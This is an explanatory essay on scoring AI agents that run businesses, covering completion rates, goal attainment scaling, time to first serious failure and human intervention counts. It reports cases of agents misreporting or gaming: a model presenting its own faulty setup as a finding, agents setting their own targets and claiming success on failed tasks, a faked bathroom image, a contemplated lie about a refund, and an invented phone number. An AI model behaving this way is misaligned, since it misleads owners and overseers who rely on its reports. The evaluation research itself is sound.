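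A weakness of partial credit is that somebody has to choose the checkpoints. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a task asks for the shortest walking route, but the marking program checks only the points along the way, so a driving route could earn credit. They had people and other agents search for such loopholes before the release. Zapier, a company that sells software for automating office work, scores its own benchmark more strictly. According to its *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, an agent must pass every check to score, and partial credit is used only to find faults. That seems right for a headline figure, as long as the partial score is also reported.

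Neither score covers damage the agent does while pursuing its goal. Yuan and colleagues describe an agent that uploaded a project to a code-sharing site but exposed a secret access key in the process. They report such side effects separately from completion.

### Would a client accept the work?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tried to automate its own staff's work. In October, it tested six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two leading models met 65% of the criteria Epoch would use to judge an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). However, Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

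Hong and colleagues warn against reading a score of 65% as two-thirds of the way to automation, because models may get the easy items and miss the hard ones. In one pilot experiment, for instance, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. It might still earn rubric credit for running the experiment, analysing the results and writing them up clearly, even though the faulty set-up makes the conclusion unpublishable.

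Newer models have not changed this result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task in November. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. When analysing a data centre, however, two Claude models reached the level Epoch would expect of a contractor. Whether an output is complete can therefore depend on the kind of client.

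The choice of tasks also partly explains why none of the 11 was completed. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task from the October trial because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that models can do helps show what they still can't do, but it also tends to keep completion rates low however good the models become.

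*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) applies the acceptance standard to paid freelance work. It uses 240 past projects, bought mostly from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork, each with the client's brief and the professional's finished work. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. Evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would reject it, accept it, or accept it and find it better than the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is judged acceptable or better.

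Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics but found them inadequate, especially for design, where work could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and in November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

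Accepting a project depends on evaluators' judgement, so the reliability of that judgement matters. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time. But agents were failing at nearly everything, so agreement would have been high even by chance. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The same level of agreement would be much stronger evidence of reliability now that the best agent passes two projects in five.

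Replacing human evaluators with AI has not worked well so far. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it until it matched people's verdicts on older models. On newer models it accepted far too much work. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work when people accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's when people accepted 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and the Center thinks AI judges fail to do so because they are weak at operating the software that the agents use.

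A completion rate counts every project equally, so a $200 logo adds as much to it as a $10,000 animation. For this reason, Mazeika and colleagues also add up the value of the projects that each agent completes. An owner with one large job and many small ones would probably care more about that total.

These tests all start with a written brief. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that tasks like those in the Remote Labor Index are well-defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score wouldn't mean that an agent could take over a whole profession. Mazeika and colleagues also left out two kinds of work that running a shop involves: projects that require dealing with people, and work that can only be judged after a wait, such as improving a website's position in search results.

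### Who sets the target?

Progress toward a goal like "make a profit" can't be expressed as a percentage until someone chooses an amount and a deadline. A shop that earns one dollar on its first morning has technically made a profit, but its owner would want more than that. In a hypothetical example, the target is a profit of $2,000 by the end of September. If the shop makes $1,500, the agent has achieved 75% of the target. If the target were $1,000, the same profit would be 150% of it. The percentage therefore depends on both the agent's performance and someone's opinion of what it should achieve.

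Goal completion is the result divided by the target, so an agent that chooses its own target controls both numbers. In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic gave an AI chief executive a tool for setting the shopkeeping agent's objectives, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss. In one message, the chief executive praised the shopkeeper for taking $408.75 that day, "208% of target". It then cited a quarterly revenue target of $15,000, of which the business had so far reached $2,649.20, or 17.7%.

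Both percentages can be correct. The first implies a daily target of about $197. At that rate, the remaining $12,350.80 would take about 63 days to earn, so whether the daily target was too low depends on how much of the quarter was left. This is unclear from the message, which also gives the remaining amount as $12,287.25, $63.55 too little. The error is small, but it is safer to calculate completion from the sales records.

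A more serious problem is that both targets were for revenue, although the shop's original goal was profit. The chief executive also forbade margins under 50%, which would have kept the shop from reaching its targets through loss-making sales if the agents had followed the rule. Still, a reader who saw only "208% of target" would not know that the goal had changed from profit to revenue.

Agents can also choose how to measure their results after they have acted. During the all-night conversation in which the two agents celebrated their "infinite pipeline", the shopkeeper listed "ultimate completion metrics" that included the length of the conversation, the 27 notes it had written and an expansion to four continents. Project Vend actually had machines in three cities on two continents. Nobody had asked the shopkeeper for anything on its list, so achieving those things would not count as completing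 its goal.

Agents are also unreliable judges of whether they have met targets set by other people. Zapier cites an analysis of its office tasks in which a Claude Opus model reported success in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and a Gemini model in 91%.

Agents can still set targets, since planning is part of running a business, but an evaluator should score the plan separately from the result. One way to score the plan is to treat each target as a forecast and measure how far off it was. By that standard, 208% of a daily target indicates a poor forecast, because the day's revenue was more than double what the agent had planned for. For the completion score, the evaluator should fix the target before the run and keep using it even if the agent later adopts another. Otherwise, an agent that sells $6,000 against a target of $10,000 can raise its score from 60% to 120% by cutting the target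 to $5,000.

### Goal attainment scaling

Goal attainment scaling is a method for scoring different goals on a common scale. Thomas Kiresuk and Robert Sherman introduced it in 1968 to evaluate mental health programmes, and rehabilitation clinics later adopted it. These clinics face a problem similar to that of evaluating AI agents with open-ended goals, because patients want different things, such as walking to the shops or going back to work, and many of these goals have no natural end point.

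For each goal, the people involved write descriptions of five possible results before treatment begins. Level 0 is the result they expect. Levels +1 and +2 are somewhat and much better than expected, and −1 and −2 are somewhat and much worse. At the end, someone compares the actual result with the descriptions. An owner could do the same for eight weeks of running a snack shop, as in this invented example.

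| Level | Staff requests filled | Profit after all costs | Complaints settled within two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 80% or more | $600 or more | 95% or more |
| +1 | 70% to under 80% | $200 to under $600 | 85% to under 95% |
| 0 | 60% to under 70% | −$200 to under $200 | 75% to under 85% |
| −1 | 50% to under 60% | −$600 to under −$200 | 65% to under 75% |
| −2 | Under 50% | Below −$600 | Under 65% |

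Suppose that the agent fills 72% of requests, makes $350 and settles 80% of complaints in time. Its levels are +1, +1 and 0. A formula combines them into one score:

T = 50 + 10 Σwx / √((1 − ρ)Σw² + ρ(Σw)²)

Here x is the level reached on each goal, w is the goal's weight, and Σ is the sum over all goals. The correlation between results on different goals, ρ, is 0.3 by convention.

With three equal goals, each weight is 1, so Σwx is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. The terms under the square root are 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 and 0.3 × 9 = 2.7, which add up to 4.8. The square root of 4.8 is about 2.19, so T = 50 + 20/2.19, or about 59.1. If the owner cares twice as much about filling requests as about each other goal, the weights become 2, 1 and 1, and T rises to 60.

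The square root makes scores comparable. If levels on each goal average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and every pair of goals has correlation ρ, then the square root equals the standard deviation of Σwx. T therefore averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and 59.1 is nearly one standard deviation better than expected. The value of ρ is an assumption, but it has little effect in this example: T would be 61.5 with ρ = 0 and 57.8 with ρ = 0.6. The number of goals has a larger effect. An agent that reaches +1 on a single goal scores 60, while one that reaches +1 on all ten of its goals scores 66.4, so agents being compared should have the same number of goals.

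People can set the levels too low. If the owner had made every level one step easier, the same eight weeks would have earned +2, +2 and +1, and T would be 72.8. A clinic can detect this by averaging T over many patients, because an average far above 50 suggests that its staff expect too little. The owner of a shop that runs only once has no such average, but could base level 0 on a human shopkeeper's results and have someone with no stake in the outcome write the levels. Easy levels do less harm if the purpose is only to compare two agents in the same conditions, unless both agents reach +2 on every goal and their scores can't show which did better.

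Another objection is that the formula adds up levels that are only ordinal, meaning they rank results without fixing the distances between them. Going from −2 to −1 may not be worth as much as going from +1 to +2, but the formula treats the two steps as equal. As a result, levels of +1, +1 and 0 give the same T as +2, +2 and −2. Many owners would consider the second result much worse because the agent, despite doing very well on requests and profit, left more than a third of complaints unsettled after two days.

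One reply is that whoever writes the levels can make the steps roughly equal by asking the owner whether each is worth about the same. Using the median level avoids adding, but the median is +1 in the first case and +2 in the second, so the shop that neglected its customers scores higher. It seems safer to publish the level for every goal and treat T as a summary. An evaluator can also recalculate T with different spacing between the levels, and trust a ranking of agents only if it stays the same.

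Levels written in advance can also miss good results that nobody foresaw. In Project Vend, Anthropic added an agent to design custom merchandise, and its most popular product was a branded stress ball. An owner who had written levels for T-shirts and hats would have given no credit for it, but levels for profit or customer satisfaction would have included its success. For open-ended goals, it is therefore usually better to describe the desired results than how to achieve them.

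## Time to first serious failure

The time to first serious failure is how long an agent runs before the first event above a severity threshold, which the evaluator fixes in advance. An owner who wants to leave a shop alone for a month needs an estimate of this as well as a completion score, which describes only what the agent has achieved by the end of a run. An agent could make an unauthorised payment in the first week and still reach its sales target in the eighth, doing well on completion but badly on this measure.

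### Which failures are serious?

Agents that work for weeks make many small mistakes, so without a severity threshold the first failure would often come on the first day. One way to set the threshold is to write a severity scale, like this invented one for a snack shop.

| Level | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No loss, and no customer notices | A wrong price that the agent corrects before anyone pays it |
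| 2 | A small loss that is easy to put right | A delivery that comes two days late |
| 3 | A loss over $200, a payment without permission, or a false statement that someone acts on | Customers pay into an account that doesn't exist |
| 4 | Lasting harm, or the end of useful activity | The agent stops ordering stock for good |

The time to first serious failure depends on which severity levels count as serious, so someone who sets that threshold after reading the log can choose the result. Suppose a run has a level 1 event on day 2, a level 2 event on day 9 and a level 3 event on day 23. The time is 23 days if serious means level 3 or above, and 9 days if it means level 2 or above.

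Money alone is a poor guide to severity. In one simulated run published by Backlund and Petersson's company, Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a $3.50 refund, didn't send it, and considered telling her that it had. The loss is trivial, but many owners would rather lose $200 of stock than have an agent lie to customers. Level 3 therefore includes false statements and payments without permission.

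The scale describes effects because a list of forbidden acts would miss failures nobody thought of. But someone then has to judge each event, preferably two people working separately who don't know which agent they are rating. They also need a rule for dating each failure, since a mistake can go unnoticed for days before it does damage.

### Which clock?

Suppose one agent runs a shop in a quiet office and has its first serious failure on day 20, after 400 customer messages. Another runs a shop in a busy office and has its first on day 10, after 1,000 messages. The first agent ran twice as long, but the second handled two and a half times as many messages before failing. If most failures start with a customer's request, counting messages is the fairer way to compare the agents. An owner deciding how long to leave an agent unattended still needs the figure in days.

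Agents can also differ in how often they risk a serious failure. Andon Labs gave four AI models a radio station each. The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months and the results* reports that the station run by OpenAI's GPT mentioned real political entities 1.3 times a day on average, while each of the others passed 100 mentions on several days. If a serious failure means broadcasting a false claim about a politician, the GPT station could go longest without one just because it hardly ever talked about politics. Counting failures per mention would correct for this. But a station owner might consider avoiding politics to be good judgement, in which case measuring in days would be better.

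An agent's steps, or individual actions, are easy to count, but converting the results into days can reward inactivity. In the original Vending-Bench, which limited each run to 2,000 messages, using a tool moved the simulated clock forward by between five minutes and five hours, and an agent could also skip to the next morning. OpenAI's o3-mini got furthest, to day 222, partly because it spent long periods waiting. It seems best to record the date, hours worked, steps and customer contacts for every failure, because an evaluator can't recover these measures later if nobody recorded them.

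### Runs that end without a failure

Vending-Bench already measures time to failure by counting the days until sales stop, so nobody has to judge how serious the event is. Backlund and Petersson report averages of 102 days for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 86 for o3-mini and 71 for GPT-4o mini. They also report 67 days for the human volunteer, but that is when the five-hour session ended. The human's sales had not stopped, so the figure doesn't show that the human failed sooner than GPT-4o mini.

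The human's result is censored, meaning that the run ended before the event of interest, so 67 days is only a lower limit. Backlund and Petersson also give each figure as a share of the run. The human's share is 100%, which shows the censoring, while GPT-4o mini's is 73%. Some of the models' runs were probably censored too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to a successful strategy throughout its best run, so its average of 102 days may combine runs in which sales stopped with runs in which the simulation ended first.

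Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with times until an event, has standard methods for censored runs. Take six invented runs of 30 days each. Three have their first serious failure on days 4, 11 and 19, and the other three reach day 30 without one. The Kaplan–Meier curve estimates the share of runs that survive past each day. It starts at 100%, and at each failure the evaluator multiplies it by

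1 − (failures that day) / (runs still under observation and free of failure just before)

| Day | Runs still at risk | Failures | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 = 83% |
| 11 | 5 | 1 | 83% × 4/5 = 67% |
| 19 | 4 | 1 | 67% × 3/4 = 50% |

The area under this curve is the mean time without a serious failure, with each run capped at 30 days. The curve stays at 100% for 4 days, 83% for 7, 67% for 8 and 50% for 11, which gives an area of 20.7 days. The true mean must be longer, since the three runs that had no serious failure would have lasted beyond day 30.

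The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure. The failed runs contribute 4 + 11 + 19 = 34 days and the clean runs 90, so the rate is 3 in 124 days, or about one failure every 41 days. If the risk is constant, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one failure every 14 days to one every 200 days. Six runs of a month each are far too few to measure a failure rate precisely.

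An average of only the failed runs, 11.3 days here, leaves out the three best runs and can fall as the agent improves. If an improved agent fails only in the first run, on day 4, and has no serious failure in the other five, its average drops to 4 days.

The Kaplan–Meier method also handles runs that stop early. Suppose one of the three clean runs ends on day 15 because the office closes. The run that fails on day 19 is then one of only three still at risk, so the curve falls by a third, from 67% to 44%. The result would be 33% if the stopped run were counted as a failure, and 50% if it were counted as a clean month.

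This works only if runs end early for reasons unrelated to how likely the agent is to fail. Andon Labs replaced the Gemini model at its Stockholm café partly because customers could fool it, for example by claiming a 99% discount. An evaluator who treated that run as if it had ended for an unrelated reason would make Gemini look safer than it was, because an unreliable agent would drop out of the data just before its next failure. One remedy is to count it as a serious failure when the owner replaces an agent because of its conduct.

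*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) applied these methods to 84,540 short runs. It adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can have one sweet now or two later. At each of 20 steps, an agent either waited or claimed the smaller reward, and the first claim counted as the failure. The mean time without a failure was 16.5 steps out of 20. The paper also lists a median time to failure of 17 steps. That can't be the median of the survival curve, which never fell to 50% because 82% of agents never failed. With so many censored runs, the median can only be reported as more than 20 steps.

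### What one clean month supports

Shops like Andon Market run only once, so the only evidence is often a single run with no serious failure so far. The estimated failure rate is then zero, but it would be wrong to conclude that the agent will never fail.

A more useful figure is the highest failure rate that the clean run leaves plausible. The hazard is the chance of a failure in the next unit of time, given that none has occurred yet. If the hazard is a constant λ per day, the chance of 30 clean days is e^(−30λ). Setting this equal to 5% gives

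λ = ln(20) / 30 ≈ 0.1 failures per day

After one month without a serious failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is one every ten days. An agent that fails that often on average would get through a month without a failure one time in twenty, so one such month can't rule out that rate. The agent in the six invented runs, which failed about every 41 days, would get through a month without a failure nearly half the time.

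Doubling the number of days without a serious failure only halves the upper limit on the failure rate. Supporting a claim of at most one serious failure a year takes about 1,093 such days, or three years. Ten copies of the shop could supply them in under four months, but they would support the claim only if a day in the first month is as risky as a day in the third year. A shop may file its first tax return after a year, for example, and four-month runs can't show how the agent will handle it, however many copies are run.

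### Does the risk rise or fall during a run?

Half of the six invented runs survived 30 days. If the hazard is constant, half of those would survive the next 30 days, and so on, leaving 12.5% after 90 days. If it falls or rises with time, a common choice is the Weibull curve,

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

where S(t) is the share surviving to time t, s sets the timescale and k sets the shape. The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. With half the runs surviving 30 days, k = 0.6 predicts that 26% survive 90 days and k = 1.5 predicts 3%. An owner deciding whether to stay away for three months would like to know which is right.

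An agent's risk of failure could fall over time if it settles into a routine that works, or rise if its notes slowly fill with errors. In Vending-Bench, Backlund and Petersson found no clear connection between the breakdowns and the point when the model's working memory filled up.

Most of the argument about hazard concerns a different measure, the time horizon that the research organisation METR uses to track progress in AI. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to an agent. It then fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025 it was 59 minutes, so the model was expected to succeed at half of the tasks that take a person 59 minutes, however long the model itself took. The time horizon doesn't measure how long an agent can run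 before it fails, so an agent that runs a shop for a month without a serious failure has not shown a time horizon of a month.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that METR's results fit a constant hazard for each minute of human working time. The 50% horizon would then be a half-life, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task. This may be because a long task is a chain of small ones, and failing any of them fails the whole task. A constant hazard would make the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon, or 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

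Gus Hamilton then fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found k below 1 for every model, which means the hazard rate falls as a task goes on. Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). Agents had a k of about 0.6, and people about 0.37. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, lowering k from 1 to 0.6 reduces the predicted success rate on 15-minute tasks from 84% to 74%, but raises it on four-hour tasks from 6% to 20%.

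*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that this conclusion doesn't follow from the data, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. In an invented example, half the tasks of every length are easy, with a 10% chance of failure in each hour, and half are hard, with a 50% chance.

| Task length | Easy tasks completed | Hard tasks completed | All tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
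| 1 hour | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 25% | 53% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 12.5% | 43% |

If the last column is read as a survival curve, the chance of failure appears to fall from 30% in the first hour to 24% in the second and 19% in the third, although no individual task gets safer as it goes on. This happens because attempts at the hard tasks fail early, so the attempts still running are increasingly at the easy ones. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

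Zhao proves a stronger result about METR's curve, which has the form 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50% horizon and β sets the steepness. If tasks differ in difficulty but share a Weibull shape k, any k of at least β can produce exactly the same curve. With β = 0.8, for instance, the hazard within each task could be falling (k = 0.8), constant (k = 1) or rising steeply (k = 2). Testing more tasks of the same kind would measure the curve more precisely but still wouldn't distinguish these cases. Ord was persuaded partly because the fitted k was below 1 for every model. Zhao's result weakens that argument, since a mixture of easy and hard tasks could lower the fitted k for all of them.

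The fitted curves can still predict success on new tasks from the same mixture, but not reliably at the extremes. Ord notes that the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as that of METR's curve, though the two curves fit the data about equally well.

Running each task more than once helps separate the possibilities. In the example above, if the agent tries every one-hour task twice, both attempts succeed on 81% of the easy tasks and 25% of the hard ones, or 53% overall. That equals the success rate on two-hour tasks, because with a constant hazard two separate hours carry the same risk as two consecutive ones. If the second hour of a task were riskier than the first, fewer than 53% of two-hour tasks would succeed. In Zhao's model, the chance that two attempts at a task of length t both succeed equals the chance that one attempt succeeds at a task of length 2^(1/k) × t, so the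 evaluator can solve for k.

This comparison assumes that the attempts are independent and that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao calls the second of these the prefix assumption and tested it with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each step uses the previous answer. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 chains of 24 steps eight times each, then did the same with 48-step versions that began with the same 24 steps. It got those first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short version but only 573 of 800 at the long one. A later experiment showed that most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. The drop was even larger for a second model, gpt-oss-20b, tested at lengths of 48 and 96 steps.

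These artificial exercises show that the assumption can fail, but not how badly it fails for METR's tasks. When Zhao applied the repeated-run method to METR's data, none of the main analyses showed a falling hazard, and the results for several leading models suggested a rising one. The evidence for a rising hazard depends on the prefix assumption, so the direction of the hazard within tasks is still unknown.

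Open-ended runs have an advantage in this dispute because the evaluator can record the day each run fails instead of inferring what happens in week one from separate, shorter tasks. But the hazard across all the shops can fall even if no agent is learning, since shops in offices with more demanding customers will tend to fail first.

A month without a serious failure is reassuring about that shop, whether the agent has improved or the location is easy. The difference matters when the owner opens a second shop, because a clean record that came from an easy location is a poor guide to the new shop. Running several copies of the agent from the same starting point would help to tell these explanations apart.

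### Replaying one incident

It is hard to run a real business twice from the same starting point, but Andon Labs has found a way to repeat short parts of one. On 6 June 2026, its Gemini-run radio station played "Erika", the best-known marching song of Nazi Germany's army, at a listener's request. Other listeners objected, and the agent apologised on air. This single incident wasn't enough to estimate how often the agent would make the same mistake.

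To estimate that, Backlund and Petersson's company copied the station's environment, including the agent's history of real broadcasts, and ran simulations from the moment of the request, 25 with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of its trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 refused every time. In some trials, Gemini noted the song's history and the need for care, then played it anyway. The company reports that agents with a real history are much less likely to suspect a simulation, at least for the first few turns.

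Twenty-five trials are enough to separate Grok from Claude, but they leave wide margins of error. A model that plays the song in half of 25 trials could have a true rate from about 30% to 70%. With no failures in 25 trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 11%, so the two models that always refused might still play the song occasionally.

The replay measures the chance of failure once someone makes the request. To estimate failures per month, one also needs to know how often such requests arrive:

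failures per month = requests per month × chance of failure per request

If listeners make two requests like this a month, a model that accepts half of them would fail about once a month. If they make one every two years, the same model would fail about once every four years. Andon Labs also chose this incident because a Gemini model had failed it, so requests that Gemini handles well but Claude doesn't would never have prompted a replay. The results are therefore weak evidence about which model would make the better DJ overall.

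In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tried to avoid this selection problem by having an unreleased model write the next reply in a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations. Because the sample reflects what users ask, the share of bad replies can be used directly as a forecast of their rate after release. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking, which was forecast at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies but occurred at 35.2.

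Williams and colleagues replay only one reply at a time, so their method would miss a shop slowly running out of stock over three weeks. For failures that happen in a single decision, such as accepting a song request or a false discount, a shop could similarly replay a random sample of its customer messages. It could then use incident replays for requests too rare to appear in the sample.

### Why the first failure says little about the tenth

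The time to first failure ignores everything that happens afterwards. Suppose agent A has its first serious failure on day 20 of a 30-day run and then fails every second day, for six failures in all. Agent B fails on day 5 and never again. Agent A lasted four times as long before its first failure, but most owners would prefer agent B. (Both are invented.)

A first failure can make later ones more likely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest Vending-Bench run, in which it never stocked the machine, went wrong because the model believed its orders had arrived when they hadn't yet. It then searched for a support team that didn't exist, announced that the business was closed, and tried to contact the FBI because the daily fee kept coming out of its account. Treating these as independent failures would be a mistake, because nearly all followed from the first.

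A first failure can also lead to a correction. The owner may block the kind of payment that went wrong, or the agent may write itself a rule. After the apology for "Erika", the station's history contained a warning about the song. If a correction works, the later failure rate applies to a different set-up from the one that first failed.

Later failures may also have different causes. In the marshmallow experiment, agents that gave in during the first six steps cited impulse or craving 43% of the time. Among those that gave in during the last six, this fell to 16%, and fatigue became a common reason. Bogdanov and colleagues rightly treat these explanations as model output, not proof of why the agents failed. Still, a fix for impulsive early failures might not prevent later ones.

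For runs that continue after a failure, an evaluator can plot the average number of serious failures per run up to each day. Agent A's line stays at zero until day 20 and climbs to six by day 30, while agent B's rises to one on day 5 and stays there. The evaluator needs a rule for when one failure ends and the next begins, such as counting everything that follows from the same mistake as one failure. Under that rule, Claude's search for support, its closure notice and its attempt to reach the FBI would count as part of one failure, which began with the missing stock.

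## Human interventions per unit of time

An agent can also avoid serious failures because people keep stepping in. If the owner of a snack shop cancels three bad orders in a month, the shop may avoid a serious failure that month because of the owner rather than the agent. An intervention is a human action that changes the course of the run. Counting interventions helps show how much the result depended on people. The intervention rate is the number of interventions divided by the exposure, such as the hours of operation.

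### Which interventions count against the agent?

People step in for many reasons, and only some of them reflect badly on the agent. This table sorts interventions by reason, with invented examples.

| Class | Example | Does it count against the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical work | Someone puts a delivery on the shelves | No, unless bad planning made the trip necessary |
| Approval required by rule | The owner signs off an order over $500 | No, because the rule created the need for it |
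| Answer to a question | The agent asks which fridge it may use | Only if it had the answer or could have found it |
| Correction | The owner cancels an order for 400 melons | Yes, unless the owner has just changed plans |
| Rescue | Someone restarts an agent that has stopped | Yes, unless something outside the agent stopped it |

A language model can't stack shelves, as staff did in Project Vend, so counting physical work would mostly measure how busy the shop was.

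An agent's questions are harder to judge. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looks at why Claude Code, the company's programming agent, stops work to consult its user. The agent offered a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, asked about a vague request in 13%, and lacked a password or other access in 12%. Most of these stops seem reasonable, and counting every question against the agent would encourage it to guess, which can do more damage than asking.

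Users also interrupt for reasons other than correcting the agent. In 32% of cases, users supplied missing technical context or corrected something, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. But in 19%, the user had received enough help, wanted to do the next step personally, or had changed the requirements. Claude itself sorted these cases, so the percentages are approximate.

### How precise is the rate?

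Suppose an agent runs a shop for 240 hours and people intervene 12 times, or once every 20 hours on average. If interventions happen independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. An agent that averages 6.2 interventions per 240 hours would have a 2.5% chance of needing 12 or more, and one that averages 21 would have a 2.5% chance of needing 12 or fewer. Dividing 240 hours by these two averages gives a 95% confidence interval of one intervention every 11 to 39 hours.

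Intervals this wide make it hard to compare agents. If a second agent had 6 interventions in 240 hours, compared with the first agent's 12, the difference could be due to chance. Two agents that needed help equally often would split 18 interventions at least this unevenly about 24% of the time.

Sorting the interventions by class makes the rate more relevant but even less precise. Suppose the 12 are five restocking trips, three approvals, two answers, one correction and one rescue, and that the agent already had one of the answers. Only that answer, the correction and the rescue count against the agent, which gives a rate of one every 80 hours, with an interval from 27 to 388 hours.

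Interventions also tend to come in bursts, since one expired password can require three in an afternoon. If all 12 came in four such bursts, the run contains only four independent events, or one every 60 hours, with an uncertainty interval from 23 to 220 hours.

### Hours, steps, decisions or minutes?

Here are two invented runs of 240 hours each. A decision is a choice that affects the business, such as which supplier to use.

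| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 12 | 24 |
| Steps | 6,000 | 24,000 |
| Decisions | 300 | 300 |
| Human minutes | 240 | 48 |
| Interventions per 100 hours | 5 | 10 |
| Interventions per 1,000 steps | 2 | 1 |
| Interventions per 100 decisions | 4 | 8 |
| Human minutes per hour of operation | 1 | 0.2 |

Run A needed less help per hour and per decision, while run B needed less per step and took up less of people's time. Human minutes are usually the most useful of these figures to an owner because they can be converted into wages. But they understate how disruptive interruptions can be, such as a two-minute question at three in the morning.

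Steps are the weakest denominator. AlShikh and colleagues use them in their autonomy index:

autonomy index = 1 − interventions / steps

In their example, people intervene in 5 of the 50 steps of a financial audit, so the index is 90%. If the agent had also reread its notes 50 times, the index would be 95%, and with 450 extra steps it would be 99%, although the agent would have needed just as much help. A long-winded agent therefore gets a higher index even if it isn't gaming it. Steps also vary in how much work they involve. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-Eval*, point out that the number of steps can stay the same while the reasoning in each one grows. They found that one scaffold used up to 31.2 times as many tokens as another on the same task, although the two scaffolds had similar overall success rates.

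Decisions are a better unit in principle, since an owner who tells the agent to stop selling drinks has intervened only once but has taken over an important part of the planning. But they are hard to list. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) describes a method in which a language model reads a session, lists the meaningful decisions and attributes each to the user or to Claude. Across about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Someone could apply the same method to a shop's logs, but the result would depend on which decisions the model classifies as meaningful.

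### The CRUX app experiment

In the first CRUX trial, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were less interested in the code than in the other work required, including signing the app digitally, putting a privacy policy online, filling in Apple's questionnaires and responding to any objections from its reviewers. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw, and had a virtual Mac, an email account and an Apple developer account. The count of interventions excludes the roughly eight hours people spent setting this up.

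The team checked on the agent once a day, and the agent could ask for help at any time. They told it that this was an evaluation and that unnecessary requests for help would count against it. They let it hand over some obstacles, such as CAPTCHAs, because they worried that it might otherwise avoid asking for help even when it should.

The agent built a breathing exercise app and submitted it within 45 minutes. Apple took ten days to approve it. People intervened five times during the run. Kapoor and colleagues attribute four of the interventions to Apple's requirements or their own set-up, and mention security prompts that Apple prevents software from clicking, a scaffold crash, and the approval the agent needed before publishing.

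They consider only one intervention avoidable. The agent asked for help because it couldn't find login details the team had already given it. A team member suggested reusing them, but the agent instead found another access key in the place it expected and carried on.

Even this careful count involves judgement. The scaffold is part of the agent an owner would use, so one could reasonably count the crash against the agent. The agent would then be responsible for two of the five interventions.

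The phone number that the agent invented for Apple's review form is a bigger problem for the count. The team discovered it only in a later review, so nobody intervened and the count stayed at five. If the agent had asked for the correct phone number, as it should have, the count would have risen to six. A simple total therefore gives the agent a better score for making something up than for asking. Under the classes above, the request would have been a justified question and would not have counted against the agent.

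Kapoor and colleagues suggest that the agent may have used a fictional number partly because it knew about the evaluation. It also knew that unnecessary requests would lower its score, which might have discouraged it from asking. One case isn't enough to tell whether either factor affected its behavior.

The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went to building and submitting the app. Nearly all the rest was spent checking whether Apple had replied, because the team had set the agent to wake every five minutes instead of the scaffold's usual thirty. Partway through, the agent reduced the running cost from $35 an hour to $3 by handing work to subagents and keeping shorter memory files.

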